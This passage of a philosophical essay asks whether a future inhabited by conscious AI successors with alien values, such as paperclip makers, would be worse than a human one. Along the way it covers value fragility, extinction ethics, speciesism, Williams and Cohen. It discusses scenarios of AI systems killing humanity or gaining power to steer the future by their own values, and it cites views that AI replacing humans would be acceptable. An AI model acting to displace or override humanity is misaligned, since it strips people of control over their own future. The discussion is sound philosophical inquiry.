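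| What the machine maximises | Pleasure | Variety | Real worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pleasure × variety | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Pleasure^0.6 × variety^0.4 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Pleasure alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 × pleasure + 0.49 × variety | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The machine in the second row gives variety too little weight, but this loses only 4% of the worth. The third machine ignores variety and destroys everything, as in Yudkowsky's examples. The machine in the last row gives pleasure and variety almost equal weight, but it puts all its effort into pleasure because it adds the two where it should multiply them. In everyday choices it would still seem to have the right values, since it would increase variety whenever this didn't reduce pleasure.

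Carlsmith thinks something like the last row is the best general argument for fragility. People call it "extremal Goodhart". Two measures of value can agree about ordinary cases but disagree when a powerful mind searches a far larger range of possibilities for whichever scores highest on one measure. He borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander. Several San Francisco train lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train passengers board for that stretch, but after it one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs.

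Carlsmith leaves open whether value is fragile in this way and asks whether the argument would also count against human beings. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful experiences that had no contact with reality. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday matters, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might leave it empty. If small differences in values are disastrous when a powerful mind acts on them, most people's values may be disastrous by one another's standards. Someone could even conclude that the future will be worthless unless they personally take charge of it today, since even reading a book might change their values.

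Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion and thinks many humans would do far better with the future than a machine that makes paperclips. Yudkowsky could say that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. If something else keeps differences among humans from being disastrous, it might also make some differences between humans and machines less dangerous.

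This counts against the claim that *almost any* departure from human values would ruin the future, but it does much less to defend the empty future, which contains no experience. The fragility argument is mainly about how likely people are to end up with a worthless future, and someone could reject it and still think that the empty future would be worthless. The argument also depends on judging that endless repetition, deluded bliss and discoveries that nobody is conscious of are worth almost nothing, rather than on sadness. Hedonists will reject the first two judgements. The third has much wider support, though Carlsmith knows a few people who doubt that consciousness matters so much.

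### Dying out and being extinct

How bad an extinction is depends on both the process of dying out and the state of being extinct, which people often confuse. Suppose that the machines kill 8 billion people in a week to clear the ground for their cubes. If everyone took the harmless pill beforehand, it would spare them the grief of that week. It would also spare them a despair peculiar to extinction, because they couldn't comfort each other with the thought that the world would go on. But they would still lose the rest of their lives, which is a very strong reason to stop the machines, even for someone who doesn't care what fills the galaxy afterwards.

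Suppose everybody freely decides to have no children, and the last people die contentedly at ninety. Some philosophers think nothing bad has happened. In their view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that dying out involves, and once nobody is left, nobody is worse off. Sidgwick wrote that for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime, because it would prevent so much happiness. David Benatar holds that being extinct would be better than continuing. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He still condemns killing people to bring about extinction.

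The table shows which reasons in these arguments would remain after everyone had taken the pill. The last row comes from Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who suggest that if we let humanity end, we would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations.

| Reason against the outcome | Machines kill everyone | Nobody has children | Who would deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose the rest of their lives | Remains | Doesn't arise | Epicureans, who think death harms nobody |
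| Nobody has good experiences afterwards | Remains | Remains | Benatar, and anyone who thinks a loss must be somebody's |
| Something valuable for its own sake has ended | Remains | Remains | Fanciullo |
| Past sacrifices come to nothing | Remains | Remains | Fanciullo |

Two people can therefore agree that someone must stop the machines but disagree about whether the empty future is bad. Ruth can find out whether they disagree by asking them about the version in which nobody has children. If someone objects only to the killing, Ruth's point that nothing in the empty future has any experience won't persuade them, and she will have to argue that it matters whether good lives come into existence.

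She will also need to make that point more precise. As far as anyone knows, nothing on Mars has any experience, and hardly anyone thinks this is a tragedy. The empty future is different because beings who enjoyed their lives could have existed there instead. If the only alternative were Fanciullo's endless generations of misery, the absence of experience would be a reason to prefer the empty future.

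## Judging a future full of minds with different values

The inhabitants of the populated future enjoy their lives, so Ruth can't object that nobody there feels anything. They would be puzzled to hear that somebody had grieved over them. If Ruth is still sad, she needs to find out whether she has a complaint about that future or only misses what it leaves out. That depends on how the humans disappeared, how well the inhabitants live, and whether anybody goes without something good.

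### How the humans disappeared

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill everybody and take the planet's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far better than ours. Alexander bets that if people could still defeat them by some clever trick, such as a computer virus, even those who are relaxed about AI replacing humans would want to use it.

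He doubts that this preference is a prejudice. It would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property are what matter, and says he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI that didn't use force.

The alien fleet case is a good argument for resisting killers, but it doesn't show that a human future is better than an alien one. Suppose instead that a human fleet is coming to exterminate the inhabitants of a peaceful planet, who could stop it with the same virus. They would be right to use it, and Ruth should hope that they do. If she agrees, she objects to the attack, not the attackers' species, so the case gives her no reason to object to an alien future that came about peacefully.

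In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip-making machine), Carlsmith separates two fears that people often conflate. One is that AI systems will kill everyone and take their property. The other is that AI systems will gain enough power to steer the future by their own values. To isolate the fear about values, he imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they buy paperclips with their own money and stack them in their backyards. A liberal society has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors.

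The sect's members are more productive and cooperate better than anyone else, so they come to own more and more through fair deals that also make other people richer. Suppose we know that they will never turn against anyone. Everyone else will keep a very comfortable share, but most of the galaxies will become paperclips. Carlsmith still thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to one country beating another in a race to settle empty land, not to an invasion, since nobody owns the distant galaxies yet.

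Ruth may fight if somebody invades. If the sect is winning without invading, she may compete with it and argue against it, but she may not shoot anyone. Carlsmith worries about "meddling preferences", which are about what others do with things that are properly theirs. These resemble the external preferences that Dworkin wanted utilitarians to ignore. Carlsmith allows that some things justify interfering, such as torture in a private backyard, but making paperclips isn't one of them.

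It can be hard to tell whether a future came about fairly. If the successors buy so much land that humans can't afford to raise children, they may have broken no law, but few people would say the humans freely chose to die out. From here on, suppose the populated future also came about fairly. Humans had everything they needed and simply had fewer and fewer children, while the minds they had created settled the galaxy.

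### Whether the paperclip makers live well

Matthew Barnett, who suggested the conscious paperclip makers, has argued that such minds may be worth just as much as ours. He calls AI systems that don't share human preferences "unaligned". A total utilitarian wants as much welfare as possible and doesn't mind who has it, so minds that get the paperclips they want might do as well as people who get the music they want. Barnett doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and getting either could give somebody real satisfaction.

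Barnett doubts that sharing human preferences would make AIs more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans probably evolved it separately, since their last common ancestor was an extremely simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He also points out that few humans want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most would rather keep wild places wild and spend their wealth on themselves and their families. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, it is very uncertain whether getting AI to share human preferences does any good. He is much more confident that it would be good for people alive today, because AIs that shared their preferences would try to keep them alive.

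The octopus is weak evidence about whether machines can be conscious, because octopuses, like humans, have nerve cells and bodies to protect. But this weakness affects only how likely a populated future is, since the inhabitants of such a future are conscious by definition.

It matters a great deal that these minds are conscious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) responds to a proposal to prepare artificial successors in case a catastrophe wipes out humanity. Probably few of us would want many extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of what we were doing, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or played the piano extraordinarily well. The paper raises the same doubt about a world of brilliant but unconscious AI systems, but treats the value of conscious successors with our better qualities as much less open to question.

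Nate Soares would also welcome strange minds having fun, but he doesn't expect AI to produce them, and he uses parables to explain why. In one, the drones of an Ant Queen tell a group of humans that they would love to murder them and take their resources. The humans ask whether all beings that can feel naturally respect one another, and the drones reply that this is a peculiarity of humans. In another, an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. The AI never had feelings, and it long ago had itself taken apart so that there could be more shows. Soares argues that wanting strange minds to get what *they* want is itself a human value, and that an AI will share it only if somebody works out how to instill it.

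Barnett and Soares might well both be content with the populated future if they could see it. They disagree about whether AI that doesn't share human values would lead to it or to something like the empty future. Barnett expects AI systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing to end up with values somewhat like ours, though he concedes that they might pick up human concepts without caring about the same things. Ruth's sadness about the populated future can't help settle this dispute about how AI will turn out.

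Satisfaction alone isn't enough for living well, though. A designer could create minds that love working for an owner who takes everything they make. If the paperclip makers were like that, Ruth could complain on their behalf, whatever her own taste in lives. Someone persuaded by the fragility argument might also doubt that such contented lives are worth much. So suppose the paperclip makers know about other ways of living, are free to adopt them, and still prefer their own.

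### Whether anything good is missing

The populated future has no human music, but it's hard to say who is worse off for that. If the inhabitants could enjoy music, they are missing something good, and Ruth could help them by leaving recordings. If they could never enjoy it, its absence isn't bad for them. She could say that music is good in itself even where nobody can appreciate it, but the paperclip makers' art might be good in itself too, and she hasn't seen any of it.

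In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several debates in which Robin Hanson pressed people about how much change they could accept. Katja Grace told Hanson that it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. Hanson answered that human values have already changed enormously, for instance about family, work, gender and religion. She suggested that some core values, such as happiness, had stayed much the same. He replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

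Hanson then suggested that Ruth consider a series of increasingly broad positions. Someone might say that a particular song can disappear as long as people still like hip hop, then that hip hop can disappear as long as people still like music, and finally that music can disappear as long as people enjoy something equally complex and difficult that lets them show skill. Hanson was bothered that he could find no principle for deciding where to stop.

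If Ruth would be content near the top of the ladder, she may have little to object to, since the paperclip makers seem to take great care over their clips. If she stops at music, she doesn't need a principle for stopping there. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Her answer seems right if subjectivism about reasons is true, but it gives Ruth a reason that someone higher up the ladder may not share.

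Hanson had a similar argument with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, though he doesn't share them. Mowshowitz thought people from the past, after some shock, would likewise approve of most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson listed changes they might not approve of: we no longer worship their gods or honour family lines, and we talk back to authority.

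We judge these changes by the values they gave us, so we would probably approve of them whether or not they were improvements. Our approval is therefore weak evidence that the next large change will be good. Hanson's history does show that people can live contentedly with changes their ancestors would have mourned, though those ancestors, like the villager in 1300, may have been right to mourn some of them.

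In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that if evolution continues, our distant descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply want to have more descendants, and will know that this is what they want. Minds that pursue this goal directly should leave more descendants than minds with a jumble of other desires. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, but he wouldn't stop this evolution. Stopping it would require a strong government over the whole of civilisation, which he thinks would risk slow decay.

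The prediction is very speculative, and Hanson admits there may be many stable outcomes, some of which might preserve other values. But even a weaker version affects Ruth's comparison. She should compare the populated future with whatever human descendants would be like by then, rather than with the present going on for ever. If they too would have given up music, its absence gives her no reason to prefer them to the paperclip makers.

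### The charge of speciesism

If Ruth still prefers the human future, someone may call her prejudiced. According to a Business Insider report that Alexander quotes, Google co-founder Larry Page, at Elon Musk's birthday celebration in 2015, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human.

The AI researcher Richard Sutton holds a view similar to Page's. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he says that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thinks it would be OK for humans to go if they really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be. In the same essay, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people believe humans should get out of the way, but those who do are very influential. He has heard people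 at AI conferences suggest that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

In another interview that year, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we can choose whether to be proud of AI successors as our offspring or horrified by them. Even if people can choose how to think of their successors, they can't choose which feeling fits. A father can't make his son's cruelty admirable by deciding to be proud of it. Horror seems hard to justify if the successors live well and harmed nobody, but Ruth feels sad, not horrified.

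Critics use "speciesism" to mean giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species. Ruth would be speciesist if she thought a paperclip maker's pain mattered less than an equal human pain. But she can count both pains equally and still hope that human beings last, as a mother can hope her own family continues without thinking other families matter less.

Barnett would still call that hope speciesist if it is for the species itself and not just its members. He says people who put the survival of humanity first might accept delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years, and so letting billions die, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would be terrible, which is a reason not to give the species overwhelming weight, but we could still give it some. Ruth could care about the survival of humanity and still want everyone to have the cure without delay.

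### Williams and the aliens who know better

Bernard Williams defended a stronger loyalty to humanity in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams starts by denying any cosmic ranking of importance, so people who give humans special consideration may only mean that humans matter more *to us*. Appealing to language or culture doesn't justify this independently, since these too are valuable because we value them. The same is true of rationality and the capacity to feel, so philosophers who value those properties, and not humanity as such, have no firmer foundation than Williams.

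Suppose that aliens who are wiser and better than us come to Earth and conclude that things would go better if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams thought that we could intelligibly refuse, out of the kind of loyalty a people shows when it defends its culture against absorption by another. Even if the aliens had the better argument, a human being could still ask, "Which side are you on?" (Williams, quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). Williams also warned that the hope of improving humanity until everything about it is justified can come dangerously close to self-hatred.

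The philosopher Julian Savulescu replied that species membership is arbitrary in a way that consciousness and rationality aren't. He imagined discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind very much, which seems to show that we never cared about species. Grau answers that by "species" Williams meant the ordinary idea of our own kind, not the biologist's concept. That idea has more to do with a shared life than with genes, so it would include our silicon neighbours.

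This is a good defence of Williams, but it makes his view less useful to Page's opponents. If silicon neighbours can count among us, perhaps artificial minds who grew up with us could too. Loyalty to humanity would then give Ruth a much stronger objection to strangers with no connection to us than to successors who had kept up much of our way of life.

Like other objectivists about reasons, Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. Grau points out that even if reasons of this kind exist, some could be reasons for humans to care about humanity. To show that Ruth's loyalty is a mistake, Savulescu would need to argue that humans have no such reason, not only that pain is bad for everyone.

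### Whether a racist could say the same

A racist could copy Williams's defence almost word for word. He could admit that his race has no cosmic importance and say that it simply matters more to him and others like him. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, makes a similar objection by asking which loyalties are acceptable when people can be loyal to a race, a sex, a nation or a species. Williams knew that ethnic loyalty often comes with lies and violence, but that doesn't rule out the racist's defence if the only question is which side someone is on.

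In 2025, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery defended a preference for one's own kind by comparing humanity to a family. She wouldn't let anybody kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next, as in the evolution from apes to humans. She would regard it as a different kind of process if apes had kept llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over.

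Panickssery says that biology hardwired this preference in her. One reader replied that a wish to hurt opponents is hardwired too, and takes hard work to set aside. The reply is fair, since many racists presumably find their preferences natural. Her comparison with a family is more persuasive, but it doesn't test attachment by itself, because killing or sterilising people wrongs them whoever replaces them. A better test would be a family that chooses to have no more children. After the last of them dies, a nicer family moves into the house. A neighbour who had known the old family for years might be sad whenever she passed the house, but she need not think the street had become worse.

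Racial loyalty usually does much more damage than this neighbour's sadness, because racists act on it by taking things from people or shutting them out. Ruth's loyalty needn't harm anybody in that way. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because most of us would find something wrong with a man's wish that his race not die out through intermarriage, even if he never hurt anyone.

We can ask him what would be lost. He might claim that his race is superior, which is false, or he might mention its songs and recipes, which people of any ancestry could carry on. If he cares only about ancestry, he hasn't helped anyone else see the loss. Ruth would be in the same position if she cared only about human DNA, so she can agree with Sutton that it isn't sacred. She would make a better case by naming particular things, such as the music, the jokes and the town's way of settling quarrels. But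 then she must admit that beings without human DNA might carry them on, and that she would have less to be sad about if they did.

### Keeping what is already here

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an argument that doesn't depend on belonging to a group. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even if something more valuable could replace them. Cohen thinks that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one cares about the amount of beauty and not about the statue itself. The bias isn't absolute, according to a review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, so a large enough gain could justify the replacement.

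Many people who are sad about the populated future may think it wrong to value humanity only for its well-being, and so to conclude that we should replace it with beings who have more. They can think this while agreeing that the inhabitants of that future would live a little better than human beings.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, shares the intuition but doubts that Cohen has explained it. We have no reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, even if we could. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it if a better one is available. Cohen's principle also favours whatever valuable thing currently exists. If a valuable forgery had replaced a lost book by Aristotle, the principle would support keeping the forgery but not recovering the original. Similarly, once the last human had died, it would support preserving the paperclip makers' civilisation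 but would give nobody a reason to bring humans back.

According to Nebel, Samuel Scheffler instead holds that we have a reason to preserve valuable things if we value them, and that valuing them involves an attachment we can form only to things we are acquainted with. This seems to describe Ruth well. She is attached to human music and can't yet be attached to the paperclip makers' festivals. She would therefore be sadder about losing the music even if the festivals were just as valuable, so her sadness is a poor way to compare their value.

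Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases our reason to preserve something on the pain of breaking our attachment to it. That explains why a council should hesitate before closing a village's only school, but the harmless pill would remove this reason along with the pain. If Ruth would still want humanity to last after everybody had taken the pill, she needs Scheffler's or Cohen's account to justify that preference.

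Nebel proposes that our reasons to preserve things come from concern for the good of things that can fare well or badly. This explains well why we shouldn't kill a person to make room for a happier one. It is less clear that humanity can fare well or badly apart from its members. If it can't, and the last humans died contentedly after long lives, the proposal seems to offer little objection to what came next.

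### How much attachment would have to count

Suppose that the populated future is worth 100 and a future with human descendants is worth 90, leaving out anybody's attachment to either. These invented values could come from Ruth's own judgement of how well everybody in each future lives, so they don't require a cosmic scale, which Williams would reject. If her attachment adds *a* to the human future, she prefers that future only when *a* is more than 10.

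| Who is judging | Human future | Populated future | Preferred future |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Someone attached to neither | 90 | 100 | Populated |
| Ruth, if her attachment adds 5 | 95 | 100 | Populated |
| Ruth, if her attachment adds 15 | 105 | 100 | Human |
| A paperclip maker whose attachment adds 15 | 90 | 115 | Populated |

The paperclip maker has as much right as Ruth to add 15 for attachment, since both are attached to the lives they know. This is the partiality problem again, and neither can use their own total to show that one future is better for everyone. They can agree that the populated future scores 100 and the human future 90 before attachment, and each can still see why the other prefers a different future. If Ruth gave the populated future only 100 because it has no music, adding 15 to the human future for having music would count the music twice.

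It also matters whether Ruth's attachment adds a fixed amount or an amount that grows with what is at stake. Suppose both futures are a hundred times larger, so that the human future is worth 9,000 and the paperclip makers' future is worth 10,000. If her attachment still adds 15, the human future comes to 9,015 and she prefers the paperclip makers' future. But if her attachment adds a sixth of the human future's value, which is also 15 in the smaller case, the human future comes to 10,500 and she prefers it. She can't tell which is right from how sad she feels, because her sadness may hardly change with the size of the loss. A fixed amount seems more plausible for the memory of one town. The case for a proportional amount is stronger if she cares about every possible human life, but she would then need to explain why each of those lives should count for more than an equally good life among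 the paperclip makers.

So far Ruth has known which future she would get. Suppose instead that creating artificial successors leads to the populated future with probability *p* and otherwise to the empty future, worth 0. Creating them is then worth 100*p*. Even somebody with no attachment to humanity should prefer the human future, worth 90, unless *p* is more than 0.9. If attachment adds 5, *p* must be more than 0.95. The human future could go wrong too, which would lower these thresholds. With these numbers, the disagreement between Barnett and Soares about what AI will be like matters far more than whether Ruth's attachment is worth 5 or nothing. Alexander reaches a similar practical conclusion without numbers. He doesn't expect the kind of AI he would be comfortable handing the future to unless people work to create it.

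Another question is who gets to decide. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very powerful AI should do what human beings would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully, as far as they would then agree. Carlsmith notes that this gives all of humanity a say, not just the programmers, and he thinks the reasons for it plausibly extend further. If AI systems with interests of their own already exist when somebody makes such a decision, it would be speciesist to leave them out because they aren't human, and having different values would be a reason to leave out many humans too. Nobody can ask the paperclip makers in Ruth's example what they want, because they don't exist yet, but she can still give their preferences some weight when she plans their world.

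Hanson compares AI successors to grandchildren who inherit property and use it in ways their grandparents told them not to. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz answered that there is a wide range between being sad about what a grandchild did with a fortune and wishing the grandchild had never been born. He asked how bad the future would have to be before Hanson wished that nobody had built AI. Hanson said he would wish that if he would have preferred humanity to live some number of years longer and then go extinct. Ruth might set the limit elsewhere. But if the paperclip makers live as well as she has supposed and nobody suffered to make way for them, she can be sad that they will never play the piano without wishing that they never exist.
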